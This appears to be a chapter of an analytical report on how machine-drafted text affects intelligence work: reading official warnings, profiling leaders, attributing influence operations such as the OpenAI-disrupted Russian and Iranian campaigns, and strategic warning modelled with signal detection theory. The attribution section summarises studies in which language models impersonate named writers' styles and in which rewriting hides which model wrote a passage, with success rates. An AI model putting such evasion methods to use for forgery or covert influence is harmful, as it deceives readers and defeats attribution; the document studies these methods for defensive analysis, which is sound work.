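The issuer's rank matters more than the phrase, because low-level Chinese commentary often uses the same language. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) recounts that Hu Xijin, editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote on Twitter in May 2021 that Chinese missiles would probably hit Australian bases if Australian troops fought in the Taiwan Strait. The threat was far more explicit than most official warnings, but it does not count as a step on the ladder because it came from an editor's personal account.

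Judging a government by its tone is even less reliable. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) interpreted Beijing's loudest warnings as a sign that it felt constrained, but others could interpret the same words as a sign of confidence.

### When a model chose the words and an official approved them

The British conclusion about the German weapon would still hold if a model had written Goebbels's promise, because he would have lost as much by breaking it.

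A slight change in wording is much weaker evidence of a change in policy when a machine may have helped write the statement. If a foreign ministry stops calling a neighbour's actions "regrettable" and starts calling them "unacceptable", it may have hardened its policy, or its staff may have switched to a new language model. The analyst can check the ministry's statements on unrelated subjects from the same weeks. If its comments on fishing and student visas also became harsher, a new model is the more likely explanation.

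Warning phrases fall between these cases. A model trained on decades of Chinese newspapers could insert "cannot stand idly by" because the phrase often appears in articles about disputes. The analyst then has to judge whether the officials who approved the text would have removed the phrase if they didn't mean it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a phrase appears in editorials in 80% of the crises in which a government is ready to use force and in 5% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 16, so seeing it raises a 5% estimate of readiness to 46%. Now suppose a model drafts the editorials and, when no warning is intended, the phrase gets past the editors anyway 10% of the time. It then appears in 82% of the crises in which the government is ready to use force and 14.5% of the others. The ratio drops to 5.7 and the estimate to 23%. If inattentive editors at a minor newspaper let the unintended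 phrase through half the time, the ratio is 1.7 and the estimate is 8%.

Machine drafting is therefore another reason to rely on the issuer's rank, if higher-ranking offices check their texts more carefully. They probably do for a *People's Daily* editorial during a crisis, but nobody has published a test of this. Atkinson and O'Bryan's sample did not include *People's Daily* or the Chinese foreign ministry.

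Translation can also obscure the fixed phrases that officials use for warnings. Godwin and Miller treat leaders' statements in China's official foreign-language media as authoritative because officials have vetted the translations. A machine translator might render the same warning as "will not ignore" in one statement and "cannot stand idly by" in the next. An analyst who reads only English could then see a change that isn't there, so she needs to compare the Chinese originals.

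### Judging leaders from their words

Intelligence services also use leaders' words to assess their personalities. The CIA profiled Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat for President Jimmy Carter before the Camp David talks of 1978. The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed an academic method that scores traits such as distrust and need for power by counting words. It scores "conceptual complexity" by comparing words that allow for shades of meaning, such as "possibly", with absolute ones, such as "certainly".

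Machine editing can change such a score even if the leader has not changed. Suppose an interview contains 30 cautious words and 30 absolute ones, which gives a score of 50%. If an aide has a model polish the transcript, and the model adds 15 cautious words and removes 10 absolute ones, the score rises to 45/65, or 69%, and the leader appears more open to other views.

Speechwriters have always made it hard to tell which words are a leader's own, which is why Hermann preferred spontaneous interviews to prepared speeches. Her preference matters more now, and analysts should treat written interviews and social media posts like prepared speeches, because a leader's staff may have drafted them with a model. A recording of a long live interview is better evidence than an edited transcript.

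A chatbot may shape even an official's unscripted answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. When AlgorithmWatch made a freedom of information request, his ministry replied that he didn't use them in his capacity as minister. Outsiders would find it even harder to learn how a leader in a closed state uses them.

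A machine's help with the writing affects some judgements more than others. If a leader adopts a chatbot's argument and acts on it, the argument is a good guide to his policy, whoever thought of it first, but a poor guide to his temperament or to how he would react in a crisis with no time to consult a machine.

### What an analyst can still learn

When a machine has helped write a message, most of the evidence that remains lies outside the wording. For example, an analyst can still learn from an intercepted order for 3,000 tonnes of fuel for a naval base, even if a machine drafted it.

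| Evidence | What it can show | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The fleet's fuel office, not the base, made the request | Someone stole the account, or an agent sent the order automatically |
| Recipient | The order went only to the units that would load the ships | An agent copies every message to the same list |
| Time | Staff sent it at 2 a.m. on a public holiday | Software sends orders in a nightly batch |
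| System | It used the naval command network, not a chat app | The navy knows that foreigners read that network |
| Approval | A named admiral authorised the quantity | He approves hundreds of orders without reading them |
| Action | Tankers reached the base on Thursday | The delivery was for an exercise or a feint |

The delivery is the strongest evidence in the table because it is a costly signal. It also takes the longest to arrive, so an analyst who has to report before then may have only the evidence in the first five rows.

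Services keep their current practice secret, so outsiders don't know whether analysts have changed how they read intercepts. George could check wartime conclusions only because the Allies had captured German records, and comparable records about today's governments may stay closed for decades. Researchers could now count warning phrases in low-level Chinese commentary to see whether they have become more common since 2022, and a service could take old intercepts whose outcomes it knows, have a model redraft half of them, and measure how much worse its analysts do on those.

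## Deciding who is behind a text

Attribution means judging who produced a text and whether anyone ordered it. A ministry's statement carries the ministry's name, and an intercepted message usually comes from an account the intelligence service already knows. Analysts have neither advantage with most open text, such as an article by an unfamiliar journalist. Language models make attribution harder because they remove the mistakes that used to give foreign writers away. They also create new evidence, because a company that runs a chatbot can see what its users ask for.

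### Four separate questions

"Who is behind this post?" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Useful evidence | What can mislead the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote it? | Habits of wording, watermarks, the model company's records | Rewriting removes the traces, and millions of people use the same models |
| Which account posted it, and who controls that account? | Login records, phone numbers, posting history | People steal, rent and share accounts |
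| Which organisation ran the account? | Shared web hosting, payments, staff, internal documents | One contractor may serve several clients |
| Which state ordered the work? | Contracts, payments from officials, intercepted orders | A firm may act for profit, or to please officials who never asked |

Confidence about one question doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that one operator runs a group of accounts. Assuming that is true, she is 80% sure that the operator is a particular company. Assuming both are true, she is 60% sure that a government hired the company. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 46%. A minister who reads "we attribute these accounts with high confidence" may think the analyst is highly confident that a government is behind them.

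OpenAI's published cases show the limits of language and working hours as evidence of who is behind a text. In *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), users posing as staff of three organisations interested in geopolitics wrote their prompts in Chinese and worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. Those hours also fit Taipei, Singapore, Manila and Perth, which share China's time zone. In the *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), users asked in Simplified Chinese for posts written as if by Americans. Simplified characters make Taiwan a less likely origin but do not count against Singapore, and OpenAI said only that the accounts "likely" came from China.

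OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) identifies a possible organisation behind a campaign whose Spanish articles ran on Latin American news sites. Almost all of these sites credited the articles to an individual, and some connected that person to a named Chinese company, but this doesn't show who paid the company.

### Recognising a writer's habits

Authorship analysis compares an unsigned text with samples by a known writer. It assumes that each person has a distinctive mix of language habits, or idiolect, and that these habits stay stable enough across texts to compare (Mikros, 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*). One shared habit is rarely enough to identify a writer. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", connected the manifesto of the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the American post, to Ted Kaczynski's earlier writings. If one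 writer in three used each expression, and each habit were independent of the others, only about one writer in 530,000 would use all twelve. Real habits are not independent, so the true proportion would be higher.

Statistical methods look at words that writers choose without thinking, such as "of" and "the". Delta, a widely used measure, compares two texts A and B on their *n* most common words:

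$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|$$

Here $z_i(A)$ is how far text A's use of word *i* lies from the average writer's, in standard deviations. If an unsigned letter uses "of" 1.5 standard deviations more often than average and a colonel's letters use it 1.2 standard deviations more often, that word adds 0.3 to the sum. A low Delta suggests that the same person wrote both.

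Machine drafting weakens both assumptions. Mikros notes that models tend by default towards average, standardised language, so a text that a chatbot has polished loses some of the irregularities that identify its author.

### Forging a particular person's style

A hostile service may want to fake a letter from a real colonel. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested whether someone could do this just by giving a chatbot instructions. They gave samples of a person's writing to GPT-4o and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in the same style. The samples came from emails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text messages by 46 people and tweets by 60. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. They then used six verification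 methods to judge whether the real person had written the result.

The methods rejected most of the imitations, and elaborate instructions produced no better imitations than simple ones. The methods' scores were most decisive for tweets and least decisive for emails, which were the closest of the three kinds of text to official letters. One method, AdHominem, mostly gave inconclusive scores. Others rejected machine imitations more reliably than genuine writing by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for machine imitations than for genuine emails by other employees.

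GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the people it was copying, so Zeng and Nini suspect that some of the methods were partly detecting machine-written text. This is a problem for an analyst because the real author may also use a chatbot, and the experiment didn't test genuine letters that a model had polished.

Suppose a method accepts 80% of the colonel's unaided letters and 5% of forgeries. The likelihood ratio in favour of a genuine letter is then 16 for a match and 0.21 (0.20/0.95) for a mismatch. If he starts having a chatbot polish half his letters, and the method accepts only 10% of those, it accepts 45% of his letters overall. The ratio falls to 9 for a match and rises to 0.58 (0.55/0.95) for a mismatch, which makes a mismatch only weak evidence of forgery.

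GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared in March 2026. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) later compared six models from late 2025, using 100 Amazon reviewers whose style varied little. Each model read three of a reviewer's texts, about 2,100 words, and wrote a new review of a different kind of product. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if an authorship model placed it as close to the samples as one person's reviews usually are to each other.

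Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. The two GPT-5.2 models and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini led largely because it copied. Under each of the two sets of instructions, it reproduced about 700 sentences word for word from the samples, while the reviewers' own texts shared only 58 sentences with each other. It copied even when the instructions forbade it. An analyst who has the same samples as the forger could catch this with a simple search for repeated sentences.

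For five of the six models, the reviewers with the most uniform style were the easiest to imitate. The researchers chose only consistent writers, so their success rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary people. Officials who write formulaic letters all day probably resemble the chosen reviewers more than ordinary people do.

Determined attackers do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models defeated verification in up to 78% of attempts to impersonate someone and up to 92% of attempts only to hide the real author.

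The three studies are compatible if the result depends on effort. A chatbot user with a few samples will usually fail to pass as a particular person, while someone who designs the attack around the verification system can often succeed. Neither of the 2026 studies tried fine-tuning, or further training a model on one person's writing. An intelligence service that has stolen a colonel's mailbox has plenty of material for that. Most influence operations don't need to imitate a real person, because their authors are invented and have no earlier writing to match.

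### Naming the model

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven models wrote a passage about financial risk. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| What happened to the passage | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Translation into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 53.1% |
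| Rewriting to avoid identification | 46.9% |
| Rewriting in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

Rewriting hid which model wrote the passages much better than it hid that a machine wrote them. A separate detector still distinguished the rewritten passages from human ones almost perfectly. Its task may have been easier because the human texts were extracts from company filings, while the machine texts were summaries.

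Armstrong also tested a version of the classifier that could return no answer. After the rewriting in the style of company filings, it still returned one incorrect model for each of 41% of the passages. An analyst should therefore not rely on a single confident answer unless she knows that nobody has rewritten the text.

Attribution worked better on Gupta and Ishihara's reviews. A classifier identified whether each review came from a human or from one of the six models with about 87% accuracy, even though the models were imitating particular people. The difference is probably because a model that imitates a person keeps many of its own habits, while a second model that rewrites the text replaces them with its own.

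Knowing which model wrote a text is weak evidence of who was operating it. If 60% of state A's operators use ChatGPT and 50% of everyone else's do, finding that ChatGPT wrote a post has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favor of state A. The model's name is more useful as a lead, because investigators can use it to find the company that may hold records. If the operator ran an open model on his own computer, no company will have records of its use.

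### The Russian research centre

Two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which the company released on 8 October 2026, show what those records can contain.

The Russian operation that OpenAI called "Dark Clark" ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, which described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region and on relations with India. Its operators recruited local people to interview experts and write reports. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI found that these employees had apparently worked in good faith, unaware of the Russian connection. Much of the centre's published material appeared to be their original research. The operators seem to have controlled the centre through an invented person, "Mia Clark".

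The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of its work targeted politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write some of the fakes, including "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But they mostly used it to write progress reports to an unidentified superior.

According to one report, in May 2026 the operators used an email address that imitated Lima's regional education authority to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring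 Bandera's admirers from entry.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind “False Front” Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. Their reports were therefore better evidence of who they were than of what they had achieved. An analyst who believed every claim would have attributed other people's work to this group.

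The operators wrote mainly in Russian and appeared to be based in Russia. OpenAI doesn't allow access from there, so they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI saw signs of a link to Politology, also known as La Compania, which earlier reporting describes as a successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a specific group, and the published evidence does not show that the Russian government ordered it.

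### The Iranian journalists

The other operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists. Its operators wrote long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then used ChatGPT to improve them and to draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names at about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

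NPR names two of the outlets. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since taken down their author pages. Daily Kos, an American political site, carried posts in its community section, which anyone can join and where staff don't review posts before they appear.

The same operators produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but the comments attracted little attention. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and their users wrote most of their prompts in Persian. OpenAI thought the activity resembled a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but it could identify neither the firm nor the client, so it left open which state, if any, had ordered the work.

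### What only the company could see

An outsider could have checked whether the seven journalists existed and asked the Lima authority whether it had sent the email. Only OpenAI could see the prompts, the language they were written in and the reports to a superior. OpenAI can also use its records to connect items that look unrelated. In *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (Axios, 2025), the investigator Ben Nimmo said of an earlier Chinese case that his team could not have linked the operators' tweets to their web articles without seeing how they used AI.

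Prompts also show what an operator wants left out. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users behind a campaign against American tariffs asked for images and comments that featured President Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. A reader of the finished posts would see only criticism of tariffs.

Usage records can also distinguish an organiser from hired help. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a scheme that placed fake job applicants with companies. The scheme's core operators tried to automate résumés and wrote what looked like advertisements for recruiting contractors. OpenAI distinguished them from the contractors by their different patterns of activity.

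A detector would have missed most of the Russian operation, because people had written much of the centre's research. Authorship analysis might have correctly identified a researcher in Buenos Aires as the writer of a report, but an analyst could then have wrongly concluded that the centre was a genuine local body. A detector might have flagged the Iranian articles, but honest journalists also use chatbots to improve their English, and the flag would not have shown which country was behind the articles.

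Company evidence has limits too. The October 2025 edition of the same OpenAI series describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on context. A company also sees only its own service. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation from Russia that looked like the work of a marketing company and had used other firms' tools to make videos. Outsiders can't inspect the prompts, and OpenAI sometimes has a stake in what it reports. The accounts linked to the tariff campaign, for example, were probably also spreading a false story that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

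### Weaker language clues, worked through

Suppose an analyst estimates a 30% chance (odds of 3:7) that state A ran a set of articles, based on who would gain and what A has done before. The articles contain mistakes typical of people who speak A's language.

Before language models, she might have expected such mistakes in 50% of A's operations and 5% of everyone else's, a likelihood ratio of 10. Finding them would then have raised the odds that A was responsible from 3:7 to 30:7, a probability of 81%.

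Now A's operators have chatbots correct most of their text, and anyone else can ask a chatbot to add the same mistakes. If the mistakes appear in 9% of A's operations and 6% of other operations, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Finding them then raises the odds that A is behind the text from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of 39%.

Clean text is now weak evidence too. An absence of mistakes used to lower the estimate from 30% to 18%, but now lowers it only to 29%. Careless operators still leave some clues, such as the Slavic phrasing in the fake Burke Institute's articles, but analysts can no longer expect to find them.

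Other evidence can make up the difference if its likelihood ratio is at least 10/1.5, or about 6.7. If payment records connect the website to one of A's earlier operations, and she thinks that link is 8 times as likely if A is responsible as if A is not, the odds that A's people ran the site become 36:7, or 84%. If half of such operations are private ventures, the probability that A's government ordered this one is only 42%.

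### Four ways to be wrong

A foreign content farm that praises one candidate can look like a state operation. In 2016 BuzzFeed News traced more than 100 pro-Trump websites to Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, where young people ran them mainly for advertising money. The case may not have been purely commercial, since journalists reported in 2018 that investigators were examining possible Russian links. A network's finances are usually a better guide to who runs it than its politics, because a content farm tends to drop a subject that stops making money, while a state can keep publishing at a loss.

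**Contractors.** In July 2019 an American judge criticised the government for publicly linking the Russian state to the 2016 campaign of the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's company, because the indictment had not alleged this. The judge did not say the link was false, and that October the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the Russian government had tasked and supported the company.

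Tracing a campaign to a private firm doesn't rule out a government sponsor. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that in May 2024 OpenAI and Meta traced fake accounts posing as Jewish students and African Americans to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. A week later, The New York Times reported that an Israeli ministry had paid for the campaign. The ministry denied paying for it.

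**False flags.** A false flag is an operation designed to look like someone else's. In June 2016 a blogger calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian who had hacked the Democratic National Committee. A Motherboard journalist questioned him in Romanian, and his answers were clumsy. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with running the persona. According to the indictment, someone on a server in Moscow had searched for several English phrases, including "some hundred sheets", about two hours before they appeared in his first post. A chatbot would now give him fluent Romanian, so the journalist's test would fail. The equivalent of those searches today would be a log of chatbot prompts, which would still be strong evidence.

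Technical clues can be faked as well. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a fragment that matched North Korean hackers' tools. Researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, showed that the fragment didn't fit the rest of the program, and American prosecutors later charged Russian officers. Suppose a technical link appears in 60% of A's operations and, by coincidence, in 0.5% of other operators' operations. The link is then 120 times as likely to appear if A is responsible as if someone else is. If other operators also plant it deliberately in 5% of their operations, it is only about 11 times as likely.

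Analysts can mistake real people for bots. In April 2018 The Guardian reported a British government analysis that named the Twitter account Ian56, which was posting about 100 times a day, as a Russian bot. The account's British owner then appeared on Sky News. Chatbots make this mistake easier, because citizens who ask the same model for help with a complaint will sound alike. Shared wording and heavy posting are therefore weak evidence that someone is a bot. OpenAI's investigators say they look for deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination rather than political opinions, so they would probably not have flagged Ian56.

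### Style or records

Researchers who study influence operations think analysts lose a useful clue to a text's source when machines can write fluently. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. Editors once rejected clumsy articles, but a fluent one gives them less reason to ask who sent it. Journalists, small states and local officials are hurt most by the loss of this clue, since they may have only the text to go on.

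The opposing view is that style was always the weaker evidence and that operators still need accounts, websites, money and staff. The October cases support this view. Linvill also said that the Russians' attempt to save work with AI had helped to get them caught, and OpenAI found that both operations closely resembled operations from before AI. But a company caught these operations because their operators used its chatbot, and nobody can count those that used an open model and left no prompts behind.

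Both views can be right for different readers. A large intelligence service can intercept traffic, trace payments and ask companies for help, so it loses little when a text's style stops pointing to a country. A newspaper editor with only one emailed article loses most of their evidence. If operators move to models on their own machines, even a large service will lose access to the prompts, and evidence from hosting, payments and people will matter more. A front like the Social Research Center would still have to hire researchers and tell them what to do, and any of them could keep the emails.

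## Warning of an attack

Strategic warning tells leaders that an attack or another major hostile move is coming, early enough for them to act. Analysts may have only days to decide whether a neighbouring state is about to attack, whereas they can spend months working out who ran a network of accounts. Machine-generated text interferes with warning mainly by making quiet weeks look alarming. Analysts must then either accept more false alarms or demand stronger evidence and miss more attacks.

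### Indicators and thresholds

An army has to do certain things before it invades, such as moving units, storing fuel and setting up hospitals. Analysts list these events in peacetime and call them indicators. For each one they record what is normal, because 60 fuel trucks a week at a port is alarming only to someone who knows that 20 is usual. They warn leaders when the number of indicators that depart from normal reaches a threshold. The lists also cover political events. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, treats military and political signs separately before combining them.

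*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes the stages of warning in American practice. Strategic warning comes from high-level evidence that a state is preparing for war. "Ambiguous" warning follows as military preparations become clearer, and "unambiguous" warning comes in the last days before an attack. Copple once watched American officers try for more than 90 minutes to agree on what would count as unambiguous warning, and they ended up disagreeing more than when they started.

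A list can also contain the wrong events. In 1973 Israel expected at least 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack. Its intelligence services relied on an informal checklist, "the Concept", based on the belief that Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. The head of military intelligence therefore watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had dropped its plan to open with air strikes and meant to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead.

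Egypt had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so troops gathering there looked routine. Egypt called up reservists for the 1973 exercise and then published a notice that 20,000 of them had gone home. Israel began a partial call-up of its own reserves on the morning of 6 October, the day Egypt attacked.

### Signal and noise

In 1962, the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter used two terms from communications theory to explain the surprise at Pearl Harbor. Signals are the clues that point to the coming attack, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory information around them. Signals are easy to pick out once everyone knows what happened.

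The Americans had plenty of signals in 1941. According to Copple, the US Navy sent a war warning on 27 November and knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. Japanese stations on land sent false radio traffic while the fleet sailed in silence, and the intelligence officer tracking the carriers assumed that they were still in home waters. An hour before the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft, and the officer on duty told them it was a flight of American bombers.

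Machine-generated text adds noise even when nobody intends it, because content farms reword any rumour of war that attracts readers. A hostile service can add more on purpose. Analysts can use signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, to calculate how much this noise harms warning. The theory measures separately how well a system can distinguish an attack from a quiet week and how cautious its users are.

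Suppose a service scores each week on its indicators and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Scores in quiet weeks form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores in weeks before an attack have the same spread but a higher average. The system catches 80% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet weeks.

On a bell curve, 1% of scores lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm in 1% of weeks without an attack. For 80% of attack weeks to pass it, their average score has to be 0.84 higher, at 3.17. If there is one attack in 500 weeks, the system will on average detect 0.8 attacks and raise about 5 false alarms (499 × 0.01), so about 14% of its alarms (0.8/5.8) will be real.

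Synthetic noise now raises the average score of quiet weeks by 0.68. The old threshold is only 1.65 above the new average, so 5% of quiet weeks pass it. That produces about 25 false alarms in 500 weeks, or one every 20 weeks instead of one every two years. The share of alarms that are real falls to 0.8/25.8, or 3%.

The service can bring the false-alarm rate back to 1% by raising its threshold by the same 0.68, to 3.01. That is just below the average attack week, so far fewer attacks pass it:

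$$P(\text{catch})=\Phi(3.17-3.01)=\Phi(0.16)\approx 0.56$$

Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above the average. The service now misses 44% of attacks, up from 20%.

The service could instead keep the low threshold and treat each alarm as a reason to look at satellite images. Suppose the images confirm 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 2% of false alarms. The service then catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of attacks and averages 0.5 false alarms in 500 weeks.

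| System | Attacks caught | False alarms in 500 weeks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the noise | 80% | 5 | 14% |
| Noise, same threshold | 80% | 25 | 3% |
| Noise, higher threshold | 56% | 5 | 10% |
| Noise, same threshold, alarms checked by satellite | 72% | 0.5 | 59% |

Checking text against satellite images works well only if the two mislead for different reasons. A large military exercise, for example, would produce both worried posts and images of tanks, even if no attack was planned. Checking also takes time, and cloud can hide a port for days.

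The effect depends on the kind of noise. If machine text raised every week's score equally, including the weeks before an attack, the service could raise its threshold and still catch 80% of attacks. Noise that raises scores in quiet weeks but adds little before an attack would lower the catch rate, so an adversary would do most damage by flooding the channel for a year and stopping shortly before attacking. Noise that makes every week's score more erratic is worse still. If it pushed 5% of quiet weeks over the old threshold, restoring the 1% false alarm rate would cut the catch rate to about 47%.

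An alarm with a 3% chance of being real may still be worth acting on. Acting makes sense if the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, is greater than the cost. If the chance is 14%, the loss has to be about 7 times the cost, and if it is 3%, about 32 times. Sending a few ships to sea may pass that test when calling up 50,000 reservists does not.

An analyst can also wait for more information before alerting a leader. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which returns to Pearl Harbor, models this choice. The best decision depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving and whether the signals are correlated. Correlation matters more when forty articles may all come from one post.

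### False alerts

People respond less to each new alarm after several false ones. The CIA's study of deception maxims looked for this effect in Whaley's historical cases. Attackers achieved surprise in 92% of the cases with earlier false alerts and 67% of those without them. According to the US Army's *FM 90-2*, a manual on battlefield deception, attackers achieved surprise in all 23 cases that combined false alerts with some other deception.

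All of these cases ended in an attack, so they can't show how often a false alert is followed by a real attack. Attackers who could stage false alerts may also have been better prepared in other ways. Still, the effect is large and the mechanism is familiar. In 1942 the Germans jammed British radar at the same time each day until the operators blamed the interference on the weather, and three German warships then escaped from Brest. In 1943 the RAF routinely sent a few fast bombers to Berlin along the same route. On the night it attacked the rocket centre at Peenemünde, eight such aircraft drew 203 German fighters to Berlin.

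The false alerts in these examples required aircraft, transmitters or troops. An operator can now publish several hundred posts about a mobilisation every month for almost nothing. This will condition people to ignore only posts, unless the analyst's reports mix posts with other evidence. If the reports do, a minister who has received five false alarms based on social media may well discount the sixth, even if satellite images support it. A service can reduce this risk by recording false alarms separately for each kind of evidence and telling the minister that the earlier five were not based on satellite images.

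### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium. The officers on board tried and failed to burn the plans they were carrying for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands. FM 90-2 says the Belgian authorities thought the plans were a deception, because the Germans could not be careless enough to lose real ones. That account is incomplete. Belgium did go on alert for several days in January 1940, but Hitler postponed the attack, and the genuine warning then looked like a false alarm.

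Analysts can also dismiss a document they believe is genuine. Israeli intelligence had Hamas's attack plan more than a year before October 2023. Copple reports that officials called it "aspirational" and "totally imaginative" because they thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities.

Language models give people a reason to reject inconvenient text. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. The experiments described real scandals and varied how the politician responded. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing, but the same excuse did little to protect them when the evidence was on video. The participants were members of the public judging politicians, and ministers with classified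 briefings may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that warnings based on text may be easier to dismiss than those based on video.

Some of this distrust is justified. Suppose a service obtains a convincing copy of an attack order before 10% of attacks, and convincing forgeries used to appear in 0.1% of quiet weeks. The order has a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises a 1-in-500 chance of attack to 17%. If language models make forgeries twenty times as common, the ratio falls to 5 and the same order raises the chance to only 1%, so a leader who ignored it would usually be right.

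The analyst can recover most of the document's value by treating it as a prediction. If the order tells a bridging unit to move to the river on Tuesday, she can check on Wednesday whether the unit is there, because a forger could not have made it move.

### What each indicator costs to fake

A list of attack indicators from 2015 may contain a dozen items that an adversary can now produce with a language model, so each item needs a new estimate of how hard it would be to fake.

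| Indicator | What it takes to fake | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous posts | A language model and some accounts | A rumour, or a content farm chasing readers |
| Official statements | An official willing to be caught lying | A bluff, or wording that a model chose |
| Reserve call-ups | Taking thousands of people out of their jobs | A yearly exercise |
| Blood supplies | Collecting and cooling blood, then moving it | A very large exercise |
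| Fuel | Tankers, storage and the fuel itself | An exercise, or buying before prices rise |
| Equipment in satellite images | Real vehicles or good decoys | An exercise, or an attempt to frighten a neighbour |

These costs apply only when the service observes the event itself. A post about blood supplies is no harder to fake than one about the weather. Egypt's notice about its reservists was also only text, though it described something that would have been expensive to stage. Satellite images are hard to fake when they come from a service's own satellite or a trusted company, but anyone can generate a picture and call it a satellite image.

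Blood is a useful indicator because refrigerated red cells keep for about six weeks. A state that moves them to the front in January has to use, replace or discard them by the middle of March. But a state that wants to frighten its neighbour into concessions also has a reason to move blood where others will see it. Indicators that require real resources are therefore more useful for distinguishing real preparations from talk than for distinguishing a planned attack from a serious threat.

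### What text added before February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a good test of these indicators because much of the evidence was public and governments disagreed about it. The invasion came before chatbots were in wide use, so the problems with text were those that predated them.

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, then announced they were going home. When troops began gathering again that autumn, the earlier episode was a reason to expect another withdrawal. American and British services nevertheless warned their governments about three months before the invasion, according to Copple.

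Russian official text gave conflicting evidence about whether Russia would invade. In December 2021 Russia published draft treaties that would have barred Ukraine from NATO, a formal demand it had not made in the spring. But officials denied any plan to invade and described the troop movements as exercises. On 15 February the defence ministry said some units were returning to base, and the next day an American official said Russia had instead added as many as 7,000 troops.

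The denials, like the reassuring posts from the port towns, provided almost no evidence, while physical preparations provided more. In late January Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, though a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. Copple counts the field hospitals that Russia had set up near the border by 19 February as a tactical warning. Suppose that an analyst put the chance of invasion at 25%, and thought that such medical preparations would accompany 60% of invasions and 3% of exercises. Seeing them would raise her estimate to 87%, because they are 20 times as likely with an invasion as with an exercise. Another hundred denials would leave her estimate at about 87%.

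One of the most useful pieces of open evidence was a video's metadata. On 18 February the Russian-backed leader in Donetsk announced an emergency evacuation in a video presented as a response to that day's events, but the metadata showed that he had recorded it two days earlier. An intelligence service that kept only a transcript would have missed this.

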